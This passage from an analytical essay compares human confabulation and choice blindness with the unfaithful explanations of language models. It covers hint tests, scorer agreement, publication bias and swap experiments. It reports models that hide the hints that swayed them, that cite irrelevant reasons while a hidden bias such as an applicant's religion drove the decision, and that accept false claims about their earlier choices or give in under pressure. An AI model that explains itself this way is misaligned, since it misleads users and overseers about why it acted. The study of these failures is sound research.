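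People who become suspicious but say nothing are harder to classify. The later detections in the face study came from people who mentioned a suspicion only in the interview. Some of them may have had doubts at the time but politely given reasons for choosing the face they were holding, and those reasons would not be confabulation. Others may have become suspicious only when the interviewer's questions suggested that something was wrong. The interview is the kind of second awareness measure that Shanks recommends, but it isn't independent, because its questions can create the suspicion they are meant to detect.

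## Checking what the scoring could detect

Researchers count a false explanation only if someone recognises it as false, so they can miscount even if they keep every trial. *Detectability* is the probability that someone recognises a false explanation as false. It can differ so much between people and models that equal rates of confabulation would produce very unequal measured percentages.

### Rerunning a model and questioning a person

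A researcher can ask a model the same question fifty times, then remove one detail and ask it fifty more times. If each run starts afresh, earlier runs can't affect later ones, so the difference between the two sets of answers shows how the detail affected them. If the developer releases the full text, the researcher can also read everything the model wrote before each answer.

Nobody can do this with a person, because someone who has just chosen a pair of stockings remembers choosing it, and asking again would partly test that memory. Experimenters therefore compare groups, but as the detergent study showed, a difference between groups does not reveal which individuals an influence swayed.

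Reruns can also expose influences that nobody planted. Matton and colleagues had GPT-4o list the concepts in each question and rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed, then collected 50 responses to each version. One question described two men helping with a bake sale. The low-income man was asking for help with measurements, the rich man was checking the oven, and the model had to say who was incompetent. GPT-4o almost always declined to choose, citing the question's ambiguity. When the researchers removed the mention of the men's wealth, GPT-4o often picked the man asking for help. The mention of wealth apparently contributed to the refusals, perhaps because of safety training, but the explanations never gave it as a reason. Earlier tests on this set of questions looked for hidden social bias and did not report this pattern.

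Even this method examines only the content of the question, so it would miss the effect of the order of the answer options. Most studies of people and models check only one planted cause.

### Four criteria for questioning people

Newell and Shanks give four criteria for a good test of whether people are aware of an influence:

- *Reliability*: the answers should not depend on things that have no effect on the choice, such as a wish to impress the interviewer.
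- *Relevance*: the questions should concern information that actually bears on the choice.
- *Immediacy*: the experimenter should ask during the task or as soon afterwards as possible, before people forget.
- *Sensitivity*: the test should make the knowledge as easy as possible to retrieve, for instance by showing people the same material they saw when they chose.

(The previous section used "reliability" for agreement between repeated tests, and "sensitivity" has a separate statistical meaning later in this one.)

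An inadequate test of awareness will usually make people look less aware than they are. For example, Newell and Shanks object that asking the shoppers about position fails on relevance.

Their example of poor immediacy is a 2003 experiment in which people learned to predict the suitability of job candidates from test scores. Participants were poor at rating which scores mattered, and the experimenters concluded that the learning was largely implicit. But participants gave these ratings after 40 further judgements without feedback. They also did three of these tasks in a session, all with scores labelled A to F, so they could easily have confused one task with another. When a different team asked people on every trial how much they had relied on each cue, the ratings correlated strongly with the weights inferred from their predictions. The extra questions did not change how accurately people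 predicted.

The clearest evidence about sensitivity comes from a study in which general practitioners decided whether to prescribe a drug for 130 imaginary patients, each described by 13 facts. Ten months later, each doctor looked at 12 bar charts and picked the three that seemed closest. One of the 12 showed the weights inferred from that doctor's own decisions. Doctors included their own chart in the three 48% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. In earlier experiments with similar recognition tests, people showed far more insight than when they rated the importance of each fact. The same person can therefore seem to have good or poor self-knowledge depending on how the experimenter asks.

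The hint test does well on immediacy and sensitivity because the model writes its reasoning before it answers, while the hint is still in the prompt. However, researchers usually ask the model only to answer the question, not to explain what influenced its answer. In the face study, people explained their choice immediately, but while looking at the wrong photograph.

### Awareness tests that are too small

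Psychologists often conclude that people were unaware of something because an awareness test gave a non-significant result. Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks (2015), in *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning*, examined this practice in research on *contextual cueing*. In these experiments, people search for a letter T among Ls. Some arrangements recur, and people gradually get faster at finding the T in them. They then take a short test, typically of whether they recognise those arrangements. If the group does not score significantly above chance, researchers usually call the learning unconscious.

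Vadillo and colleagues collected 181 awareness tests from 73 studies, and 78.5% of the tests were non-significant. They could calculate the effect size *d*, which is the average departure from chance divided by the standard deviation, for 96 tests. The pooled effect was 0.31. They then removed every test that had been significant on its own. The pooled effect of the remaining tests, which Shanks later described as 67 experiments, was still 0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.22. Taken together, these non-significant results therefore show slight awareness.

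The individual experiments missed it because they were small, with a median of 16 participants per test. If the true effect is 0.31, a test of that size has about a 21% chance of reaching significance, which matches the average power of about 0.2 that Shanks cites. If the true effect is only 0.16, the chance is about 9%. A test would need 84 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the larger effect. The awareness tests were also short, rarely exceeding 40 trials, while the search task usually had more than 500. In one experiment, recognition was significantly better than chance over 96 trials but not over 24.

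The pooled result shows that these groups knew something about the repetitions, but not that the knowledge made them faster. *Task-based memory systems in contextual-cueing of visual search and explicit recognition* cites a study by Colagiuri and Livesey, who found no relationship between awareness and faster search in very large samples. *Is probabilistic cuing of visual search an inflexible attentional habit?* describes a similar reversal in a related task, where the target appears more often in one part of the screen. Researchers had also thought this learning was unconscious, until pooled data and larger experiments showed that people knew where the target tended to be.

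Recognising a pattern is different from explaining a choice, but an interview about reasons can fail in the same way. If a few people answer one vague question, their not mentioning an influence is weak evidence that they were unaware of it. Treating this as strong evidence will make confabulation look more common than it is.

### Three scorers and one set of answers

Scorers disagree about how to interpret a model's explanation, even though they can read it. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three automatic scoring methods to the same 10,276 influenced answers from *Lie to Me*.

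| Method | How it works | Answers scored as acknowledging the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | Searches for 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested" | 74.4% |
| Keywords and panel | Accepts any keyword match, then has three models vote on the rest | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Judges whether the hint served as a reason for the answer | 69.7% |

(The keyword rates that Young gives for each type of hint imply an overall rate of about 82%, not 74.4%, so one set of keyword figures must be wrong. The figures for the other two methods are consistent.)

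The last two methods disagreed about 27% of the answers, although the gap between them is only 12.9 points. The panel method accepted 2,046 answers that Sonnet rejected, and Sonnet accepted 722 that the panel method rejected, so many of the disagreements cancelled out in the totals.

*Cohen's kappa* measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the professor hint, the two methods agreed on 56.5% of answers. The panel method accepted 97.3% and Sonnet 53.9%, and two scorers accepting answers at random at those rates would agree 53.7% of the time. So κ = (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) = 0.06. For all hints together, κ was 0.28.

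For the professor's hint, the panel method accepted 883 answers that Sonnet rejected, and Sonnet accepted two that the panel method rejected. In Young's example, a model writes that the professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry, and says that it also arrives at B. A keyword search counts this as acknowledging the hint, but Sonnet does not, because the text presents the analysis as the reason for the answer.

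Young considers both readings defensible, but I think Sonnet's is better for measuring confabulation. The model gave a different answer before it saw the professor's remark, so its claim to have reached B independently is probably false, even though it openly mentions the professor. But Sonnet's scoring can be too generous. It counted a remark that D fitted "the expected format" as a reference to an answer key hidden in the metadata.

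The study has no human labels for these answers, so it can't establish which method is most accurate. The choice of method affects how the models compare, with Qwen3.5-27B ranking first of the 12 under the panel method and seventh under Sonnet.

### Thinking text and final answers

Researchers must also decide whether to score a model's chain of thought (its thinking text) or only its final answer. In *Lie to Me*, an approximate keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of thinking texts but only 28.6% of final answers. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, matched the two texts for 10,506 answers that followed a hint:

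| | Final answer mentions the hint | Final answer omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Thinking omits it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

The omission rate is about 12% if a mention in either text counts, and 67% if only the final answer counts.

A person's spoken reasons are more like a model's final answer than its thinking text, because an interviewer can't read the thoughts that came before them. Counting the thinking text therefore gives models an extra opportunity to mention the cause. But counting only the final answer is unfair to models. In the models with the largest gaps, most of the final answers that omitted the hint were just the letter of an option. The prompt had told the model to select one answer, and a letter alone can't be a false explanation because it doesn't explain anything.

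A minority of the final answers look like human confabulation. On a question about diabetes and urinary catheters, DeepSeek R1's thinking supported option B, because high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth. Its final answer was instead the hinted option, D, on the grounds that diabetic patients' dilute urine leaves fewer minerals to encrust a catheter. That argument did not appear in its thinking. Young found such answers by reading a selection of more than 60 cases and does not estimate how common they are. Their frequency would be more comparable than the 28.6% to the rate of false reasons in the face study.

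The keyword figures are also rough. The search counted the word "consistent" for the hint about an earlier conversation and "source" for the metadata hint. Models use both words for unrelated reasons, and the search would miss a paraphrase such as "the person who asked seems knowledgeable".

### Leaving out a cause and giving a false one

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that hint tests confuse false explanations with incomplete ones. A short explanation can't describe everything that happens inside a model, so leaving out the hint doesn't prove that the rest of the explanation is false. The paper offers three kinds of evidence.

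The first comes from other tests of faithfulness. The researchers took reasoning that had failed the hint test, replaced it with an ellipsis, and checked whether the answer changed. If it did, the reasoning had mattered to the answer and passed this second test. The results varied widely. For one small Llama model, about 60% passed on one set of questions with black squares as the hint. For a larger Llama model with the metadata hint, only one of 471 passed.

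Models are also more likely to mention the hint at least once when they have more attempts. The researchers generated 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* responses that followed the hint would mention it. For a small Google model, Gemma 3 4B, this estimate reached almost 90% at *k* = 16 with the professor hint but barely rose with the metadata hint. The researchers take this difference as a sign that many responses that leave out the professor are merely incomplete.

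Repetition alone could explain both results. In the paper's single-response test on one set of science questions, Gemma mentioned the professor in 17% of the answers that changed and the metadata in 0.4%. If each attempt had the same independent chance, the probability of at least one mention in 16 would be

- professor: 1 − (1 − 0.17)¹⁶ ≈ 95%
- metadata: 1 − (1 − 0.004)¹⁶ ≈ 6%

A user normally reads only one explanation, and most of the time it would leave out the professor.

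The third kind of evidence is stronger. The researchers took reasoning written with the hint present but not mentioned, and gave it to the model with the original, unhinted question. They then measured

indirect effect = P(hinted answer | original question, reasoning written with the hint) − P(hinted answer | original question, reasoning written without it)

With the professor hint, the average effect was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, so the reasoning helped produce the answer even when it didn't mention the professor. But reasoning can help produce an answer and still mislead readers about what prompted it. In one example, the hint led a model to reinterpret an "electrical path" as a physical path that had to stay clear. That reinterpretation may have led to the answer, but readers wouldn't learn from the reasoning that the hint had prompted it.

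The paper is right that an omission is not necessarily a falsehood. An explanation becomes false when it credits something that made no difference or denies something that did. In the bake-sale example, GPT-4o's explanations always cited what the two men were doing, which had almost no effect on its answers, so they were worse than incomplete. Nisbett and Wilson could show more than omission because they asked shoppers directly whether position had affected their choices, and the shoppers denied it. Researchers could likewise ask models directly whether a hint affected their answers.

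### Correcting for an imperfect scorer

If researchers know how often a scorer makes each kind of mistake, they can correct the observed rate. In statistics, a scorer's *sensitivity* is the share of false explanations that it scores as false, which is the same as detectability. Its *specificity* is the share of accurate explanations that it scores as accurate. The observed rate of false explanations is then

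observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives the standard correction:

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose two groups each give 1,000 explanations, of which 400 are false, but a different scorer judges each group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Specificity | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| False explanations scored as false | 360 | 240 |
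| Accurate explanations scored as false | 120 | 30 |
| Observed rate | 48% | 27% |
| Corrected rate | 0.28 / 0.70 = 40% | 0.22 / 0.55 = 40% |

The groups confabulate equally often, but the published percentages would be 21 points apart.

The correction works badly when the scorer is poor. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* compared its automatic judge with human labels for 100 answers, and the two agreed on 80. According to the human labels, 84 explanations omitted the hint and 16 acknowledged its influence. The judge correctly identified 75 of the 84 omissions but only 5 of the 16 acknowledgements. If omission is the error to detect, the judge's sensitivity is 0.89 and its specificity is 0.31. It would therefore report an omission rate of about 69% for a model that always acknowledged the hint.

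This judge scored 83% of Gemma's explanations on the science questions as omitting the professor. The formula corrects that to 68%, but the corrected rate would be 76% if the judge had identified one more of the 16 acknowledgements, and 54% if it had identified one fewer. The formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is only about 0.2, so small errors in either estimate have a large effect on the corrected rate.

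To estimate a scorer's sensitivity and specificity for omissions, researchers need people to label a sample of explanations without seeing the scorer's verdicts. The sample must include many explanations that omit the cause and many that mention it. Researchers should check each type of cause separately, since Young's scorers disagreed far more about the professor than about the grader. *Lie to Me* compared its automatic scorers only with one another, so its rates can't be corrected this way.

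False accounts are harder to check because a human reader can't see the real cause of a choice either. Researchers need explanations that they already know to be true or false. The true ones could come from choices with an obvious planted reason, such as two identical flats at very different rents, and the false ones from swapped choices where the person praises a feature that only the option they didn't choose has. Accepting the swap isn't enough to show that an explanation is false, because some of the justifications in Wu's 2026 swap study still described the original choice.

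They would need to do this separately for people and for models, because a scorer may handle a brief spoken remark and several pages of fluent reasoning differently. In the example above, checking 100 accurate explanations from group A would give that group's specificity of 0.80 a standard error of 4 points, which alone adds about 3.4 points of error to the corrected 40%. Blatant falsehoods are also easier to catch than subtle ones, so a sensitivity measured on praise for the wrong hair colour will overstate how often the scorer catches vaguer false reasons. Sensitivity can't be measured for causes that nobody has thought to test.

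## Checking which errors reached publication

Researchers can only write up the false explanations they recognise, so those that are hard to recognise are undercounted across the whole literature as well as in single studies. Suppose two kinds of false explanation occur 100 times each, and researchers recognise 80% of the first kind and 5% of the second. The published record will contain about 80 cases of the first and 5 of the second, and someone who counts them will conclude that the first kind is 16 times as common. The correction for an imperfect scorer would recover both true counts only if we knew the two detection rates.

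### Which model errors are easy to show

Some false explanations by models are easy to expose. If a model gives reasons for answering Yes to both a question and its reverse, anyone can find the contradiction by comparing the two answers. An experimenter who plants a hint knows what to look for in the text. Readers can also redo written arithmetic, and if the steps contain a mistake but the total is right, those steps probably didn't produce the total.

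A plausible but false explanation is much harder to catch when nobody planted the cause of the answer. A model that picks a job applicant because of her name but cites her experience may write the same explanation as one that actually weighed her experience.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built an automated search for such causes. They tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions:

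1. A helper model reads 30 applications, without seeing the tested model's decisions, and guesses which features might matter.
2. For each feature, it writes two versions of an application, one that adds or strengthens the feature and one that removes it.
3. The tested model decides on both versions. The researchers repeat this for 766 to 2,500 applications per feature and check whether the decisions shift in one direction by more than chance would explain.
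4. They discard the feature if the model cites it as a reason in more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence identified them as members of a minority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed. For one applicant, it called the debt-to-income ratio a decisive problem in one version and said good credit outweighed the same ratio in the other. Unmentioned influences on hiring were similar in size, about 3 to 5 percentage points.

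The reported significance level implies that the loan decision changed for roughly 350 of the 2,500 applicants, with about 220 changes favouring the minority-religion version and 130 favouring the other. If the 130 were due to chance, about as many of the 220 probably were too, which leaves around 90 due to religion. The researchers can therefore show that religion affected the decisions, but they cannot tell which 90 it changed, so they cannot identify the individual explanations that left out a real cause. A smaller study would probably have missed the effect. With 200 applications, the expected net shift is about seven decisions, and chance alone would produce a shift at least that large about one time in six.

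The search also misses any feature that the helper model doesn't guess. Because step 4 removes the influences that a model mentions, the list can't show what share of influences models leave out.

### What is documented about publication bias

*Publication bias* is the tendency of some results to get published more easily than others because of what they show. There is good evidence of it in psychology. Some journals accept *registered reports*, judging the question and methods and agreeing to publish whatever the result. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a comparison by Scheel and colleagues, who found positive results in 96% of 152 standard psychology papers but in only 44% of 71 registered reports. The gap is very large, though publication bias need not explain all of it, because researchers may choose registered reports for their riskier ideas.

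*Footprint of publication selection bias on meta‐analyses in medicine* (Bartoš, 2024) also covers psychology, where correcting for selective publication reduced the median effect size from 0.37 to 0.26 standard deviations. *On making the right choice* examined the claim that people choose better after being distracted, which was one of the topics in the dispute over Newell and Shanks's review. The effect appeared only in small, underpowered studies, and a large replication found no reliable support for it.

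For choice blindness, there appears to be no meta-analysis, and so no test for missing studies. The closest substitute is a list in Vogel's doctoral thesis, *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection* (2024), which two of the researchers who discovered the effect supervised. Vogel counts at least 60 studies that have replicated the effect, on topics ranging from political opinions to the taste of jam.

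That is impressive evidence that people sometimes miss swaps, but it doesn't establish how often. A study can count as a replication at almost any detection rate, as long as some participants miss some swaps. In one experiment on Vogel's list, which used familiar brands of chocolate, children detected about 85% of the swaps.

Some other published rates are also well above 13%. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents noticed about 10% of swaps at the time, while children choosing toys noticed 51% to 63%. *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* reports on 119 people who each faced two swaps in an eyewitness task. They noticed 18.9% of the swaps at the time, and 60.9% when the researchers also counted everything people mentioned later. Journals do publish high detection rates, but nobody knows how many other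 studies went unpublished.

They also publish direct challenges. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) describes a computer version with eight swaps per person. Participants reported 59.8% of the swapped faces at the time, and in a later memory test they correctly picked out many swaps they had not reported. The paper concludes that people often notice a swap but don't say so, an explanation it calls "less spectacular" than the usual one. The evidence is much stronger for colour photographs, where people later identified 115 of 138 unreported swaps, than for faces, where they identified 20 of 68. People also picked about 9% of the face trials without a swap, so a few of the 20 may have been guesses.

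The best evidence in machine learning comes from a distant subfield. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed 82 articles that used machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. Of these, 93% claimed to beat standard numerical methods, and 79% of those claims relied on a weak version of the standard method. In research on similar equations, *Differentiable Programming for Computational Plasma Physics* (2024) counted 232 abstracts that mentioned positive or negative results. Of those, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both, and none mentioned only negative results.

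Researchers have few places to publish negative results. *Position* (2024), which argues that machine learning should embrace such results, reports that a major conference hosts a workshop on them, but that a journal founded to publish them had seen little activity in recent years.

Nobody seems to have measured publication bias in research on models' explanations of themselves, and the findings on fluid flow don't transfer easily. In fluid-flow research, a positive result is a method that works. In a hint test, the striking result is a model that fails to mention the hint, so a preference for publishing striking results would raise the published omission rate. A company testing its own model might prefer the opposite result. A researcher proposing a way to reduce unfaithful reasoning benefits from a high omission rate before the method is applied and a low one after. These incentives are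 plausible, but no one has shown how much any of them affects the published rates.

### From the paper to the headline

A summary of a published study can omit which cases a percentage covers. Anthropic's own summary of the hint test says that the researchers first checked that the models had used the hints. But after giving the average rates, it concludes that "a substantial majority of answers" were unfaithful, without repeating that the rates cover only answers that a hint had influenced.

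The headline of IBTimes UK's *AI's 'Thinking' Text Is Hiding the Real Reasoning 75% of the Time* omits the restriction. Anthropic measured that rate on one model's hint-influenced answers, and the headline applies it to AI in general, although the article describes the hints. The article also attributes the warning to researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, because it combines Anthropic's experiment with a separate position paper by more than 40 people from several organisations.

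IBTimes UK adds that the more troubling the hint, the less likely the model was to mention it. It cites Claude acknowledging troubling hints only 41% of the time, but that is higher than Claude's average of 25%. The claim would have been true of DeepSeek R1.

Crouse (2025) made a mistake in the other direction in the headline *Which Two AI Models Are 'Unfaithful' at Least 25% of the Time*. The article correctly gives 25% and 39% as the rates at which the models admitted using the hint. They therefore failed to mention it 75% and 61% of the time, so the headline is technically true but makes the models sound far more faithful than the study found. Someone who read only the two headlines could think that one study had found three times as much unfaithfulness as the other.

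Academics misreport percentages too. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues write in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* that 13% of participants in the 2005 face study detected the change and the other 87% justified a choice they had not made. But 13% is the share of swaps detected immediately. Those 46 detections could have come from as few as 16 of the 118 participants, if nearly all of them caught all three swaps, or from as many as 46, so between 14% and 39% of participants noticed at least one swap immediately. In a similar experiment, reported in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014), participants detected 16.9% of swaps, but 37.5% of participants detected at least one.

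Reviews of earlier work can also overstate a result. *Lie to Me* describes the research on contradictory yes-or-no answers as finding that reasoning is "frequently unfaithful" in natural settings. That research uses the weaker phrase "not always faithful" in its title, and most of its latest rates are very low.

### What corrects the record

Anyone with access to a public model can repeat a test on it. The 2026 rerun of Anthropic's hint test took one researcher about 28 hours over three weeks. A psychologist repeating the face study would have to recruit another 118 people and learn the card trick. According to IBTimes UK, the evaluation group METR reproduced Anthropic's result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet within the margin of error. But two later attempts produced a much higher acknowledgement rate for R1 than Anthropic's test had.

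This works best for models with downloadable weights, since companies can withdraw or change the others. Repeating a hint test can correct an inaccurate omission rate, but it won't reveal false explanations that the test can't detect.

Registered reports deal with selection before publication. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) recommends that machine learning adopt them, partly because repeating an experiment that somebody else ran but never published wastes money on computing time. They would suit hint tests well, because researchers could fix the hints, questions and scoring before seeing any answers. The label needs checking, however, because Marchant and colleagues' article carries the heading "Registered Report Stage II" but doesn't describe a protocol that the journal approved in advance.

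Low rates also get published. The yes-or-no research appeared at a leading machine-learning conference with a rate of 0.04% for one of its models. But the paper's title and argument are still about the failures. A paper reporting only that a model had explained itself accurately might be harder to publish. It would also be difficult to write, because a test that found no false explanations could just be poor at detecting them.

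### Why the net bias could go either way

Undetected errors lower the published rate of confabulation, while a preference for striking results raises it. The outcome depends on which effect is larger.

Suppose 20 teams each examine the same number of explanations. In ten of the studies, 50% of the explanations are false, and in the other ten, 10% are false, so the true average is 30%. The teams never mistake an accurate explanation for a false one. All ten studies with high rates are published, but only two of those with low rates are.

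| | Teams recognise 50% of false explanations | Teams recognise 90% of false explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Measured rate, high-rate studies | 25% | 45% |
| Measured rate, low-rate studies | 5% | 9% |
| Average of all 20 studies | 15% | 27% |
| Average of the 12 published studies | 22% | 39% |

Publishing habits are the same in both columns, but the published average is 8 points too low in the first and 9 points too high in the second. A statistical test for missing studies might show that eight studies were unpublished. But correcting for them would move the first average further from the true rate, from 22% to 15%, because the test cannot detect errors that the teams failed to recognise.

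The two biases may differ in strength between research on people and research on models. If the first column described studies of people and the second studies of models, the published averages would differ by 17 points even though both groups confabulated equally often.

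## What the closest existing comparisons show

In two lines of research, people and models explain their choices under roughly similar conditions. In the first, an experimenter misrepresents an earlier choice and checks whether the respondent objects. In the second, respondents say how much each feature of the options mattered to them, and researchers compare this with how much their choices suggest it mattered.

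### Swapped preferences in people

Wu tested both groups on one kind of judgement, choosing the better of two AI responses. The pairs came from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which people marked the response they preferred.

Fifty people recruited online each judged 20 pairs of responses. They had to justify ten of these judgements in writing, each on a page that showed a single response under the words "You selected this response as the better one." Four of the ten pages showed the response they had rejected. Participants objected to 18 of these 200 swaps and missed the other 182 (91%).

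That figure is close to the 87% in the original face study, but the two studies counted detections differently. Johansson's team accepted any sign that a participant had noticed something wrong. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant's justification explicitly said that the displayed response was not the one they had chosen, so a complaint about the response's quality did not count. Eleven of Wu's 50 participants objected to at least one swap, and nine others described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards, so 20 (40%) showed some awareness.

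Wu gives a 95% confidence interval of 86.2% to 94.2% for the miss rate. This interval treats the 200 swaps as independent, although each person faced four. If everyone had the same 9% chance of noticing each swap, about 34 people would have missed all four, but 39 did. This suggests that detections were somewhat concentrated in the same people and that the interval is a little too narrow.

People may also have had little to remember from the task. Participants agreed with the dataset's labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Many of the pairs were probably close calls, since the dataset's researchers and annotators agreed only about 63% of the time. Someone who barely preferred one response may have had no clear reason for their choice, like a shopper choosing among four identical pairs of stockings.

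### What people wrote about the wrong response

Wu also classified each justification by the response it described, which the figure of 91% leaves out.

| Justification | Swaps | Share of all swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Objects to the swap | 18 | 9% |
| Describes the response the person chose | 69 | 34.5% |
| Describes the swapped response | 42 | 21% |
| Too generic to trace to either | 71 | 35.5% |

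The clearest confabulations are the 42 that describe the swapped response. One participant chose a response that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star and mentioned the planet Venus. The page then displayed the other response, which called Lucifer a planet. The participant praised that response for its accurate information about the brightest object in the sky after the moon and the sun. The chosen response didn't contain that information, so it can't have been the reason for the choice.

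The 69 reasons that describe the chosen response, however, may well be true, like the smile in the face study. For example, a participant might praise the detail about Columbus's plans when only the chosen response contained it. Wu suggests that these reasons reflect an implicit detection of the swap. But participants had just read both responses, and some may have written their reasons from memory without rereading the page. They would then have missed the swap, but their account of the choice could still be accurate.

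As in the face study, generic remarks such as "Good response. I like it" are hard to score. They could be compared with the six justifications each person wrote on unswapped trials. If about a third of those were also generic, vagueness would not be evidence of confabulation. Wu found no difference in length or writing time between justifications on swapped and unswapped trials, but classified the content only on swapped trials.

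The same 200 swaps therefore give a confabulation rate of 21% if only reasons drawn from the swapped response count, 56.5% if generic reasons also count, and 91% if every missed swap counts. The 21% is the most defensible minimum. Among the 111 missed swaps with a traceable reason, 62% of the reasons described the response the person had actually chosen.

Even the 21% depends on the scoring. Four language models made the first classification, which Wu checked by hand. Three more models then reviewed only the reasons attributed to the swapped response, and reclassified 13 of them. The second review could lower the count of clear confabulations but could not find any that the first round had missed.

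### Misattributed preferences in models

The experiment with models used 200 pairs from the same dataset and went as follows:

1. The model reads both responses, picks one and explains why.
2. The experimenter replies calmly that the model preferred the other response, and asks "what specifically makes Response A the stronger response" (if the model had picked B).
3. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, classifies the reply as accepting the false statement, rejecting it or ambiguous.

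Of 15 models, nine accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of cases. The other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33%.

People missed 91% of swaps and most models missed almost none, but the two groups had different information. The people saw only the swapped response, so they had to remember what they had chosen. The models still had both responses and their own first answer in the conversation, so they could reject the false statement by rereading. People would presumably object much more often to an experimenter saying "so you preferred A" if they had both responses and their own written reasons on the screen, but Wu did not test this.

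Researchers also can't match the conditions simply by deleting the model's first answer, because a person may still remember a choice they can no longer see, while a model with no record of the choice in its context has no memory of it. The model could judge the pair again and doubt that it would have chosen A, but if it accepted the experimenter's claim that it had, this would not show that it had failed to notice anything.

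Besides helping a model retrieve its first answer, leaving that answer in view may bias the model toward it. Kumaran and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, found that a model is more likely to stick with its earlier answer when it can see it. When they told the model that the answer came from a different model, the effect disappeared. The model changed its mind in 31.3% of cases with the answer hidden and 33.2% with it shown. A model in Wu's experiment may therefore reject the false statement partly because it tends to stick with whatever appears as its own answer.

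The follow-up question is also a problem because it is about what makes Response A stronger, not why the model chose it. A model can answer by listing A's good points without making any claim about its earlier decision, as Bortolotti's Swati did when she took a question about her choice as a request to justify it. In one of Wu's examples, DeepSeek-V3 first called Response A unhelpful and repetitive, then praised it as focused and clear after the false statement. These assessments contradict each other, but the second isn't an explicit account of what caused the first choice.

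### What happened when the reasoning was missing

In another condition, the model's first answer was a label without reasons, and DeepSeek R1's acceptance of the false statements rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Wu takes this as evidence that some models detect the misattribution by comparing it with their earlier text.

The surge "from near-zero to over 50%" in the abstract of Wu's paper is one model's result, though the abstract doesn't mention this. Acceptance of false statements rose significantly in four of the 15 models and fell in one. Six rejected nearly all the false statements with or without their reasoning.

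The experiment removed R1's reasons from the conversation but left the label showing its original choice, so accepting the false statement didn't require forgetting anything. R1 may have failed to check the label or may have gone along with the experimenter. Wu's results give some reason to suspect that it went along. In a separate condition, the experimenter described the model's choice correctly but said that the other response was much better and asked it to reconsider. Among the 13 models that received this version without a coding error, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%. People can also stay silent out of politeness, but Wu could question them afterwards, and the experiment with models had no equivalent.

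Content moderation removed 31% of the trials for Command-A, a model from Cohere, so its rate covers a selected set of pairs. Wu also reports that models accepted more false statements when their original preference was "weak", meaning that it disagreed with the dataset's human label. This doesn't measure how settled the model's own answer was.

### Preferences that researchers train into a model

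The research on attribute weights comes closer to testing whether an explanation identifies a cause. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini preferences that nobody could guess:

1. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for instance, was buying a condo.
2. For each character, they drew five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute of the options. Macbeth was as likely to want a low ceiling as a high one.
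3. They trained the models on 50 choices by each character, 5,000 in all. The weights themselves never appeared.
4. They had the trained models make 50 new choices for each character, and estimated the weights behind those choices. These had correlations of 0.84 and 0.87 with the intended weights, so the training had worked.
5. In separate conversations, they asked the models to consider ten more choices for each character and to report only how heavily they weighted each attribute. They averaged the ten reports.

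The reported weights correlated with the estimated weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The models could not have inferred the weights from their own choices, because no conversation contained both choices and reports. General knowledge does not explain the correlations either, because when the models answered the same questions without the preference training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01.

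The researchers then trained the models to report. They supplied the correct weights for 50 characters, tested the models on the other 50, and repeated this with the groups reversed. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

A correlation of 0.54 can mean less than it appears to. With weights spread evenly from −100 to 100, a model that reported only whether each attribute counted for or against an option, and nothing about how much, would score

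average size of a weight / standard deviation of the weights = 50 / 57.7 = 0.87

If it got 81% of those directions right and the rest wrong at random, it would score (2 × 0.81 − 1) × 0.87 = 0.54. GPT-4o may have known more than this, but the correlation doesn't separate knowing the direction of a preference from knowing its strength. Most people choosing a home presumably want a better kitchen and less traffic, so their score probably depends more on knowing how strong their preferences are.

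### Setting the models beside people

Plunkett and colleagues say the highest correlation observed in people is about 0.80, in the study of homes and films by Morris and colleagues, and that trained models report their weights about as accurately. Adam Morris worked on both studies, which helps explain why they are so alike. But one of the two homes studies found 0.86. A more serious problem is that nobody trained the people to report, so their closest counterparts are the models before reporting training, which had correlations of 0.54 and 0.50.

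That comparison seems to favour people, but the two sets of correlations were calculated differently. Morris and colleagues calculated a correlation for each person and averaged them, while Plunkett and colleagues pooled the weights from all 100 characters. Suppose two people both have true weights of 10, 20 and 30. One reports 10, 20 and 30, and the other reports 70, 80 and 90. Each person's correlation is 1, but pooling all six pairs gives a correlation of 0.26, because the two people used the scale differently. Pooling can also raise a correlation, if people with higher weights overall also give higher reports.

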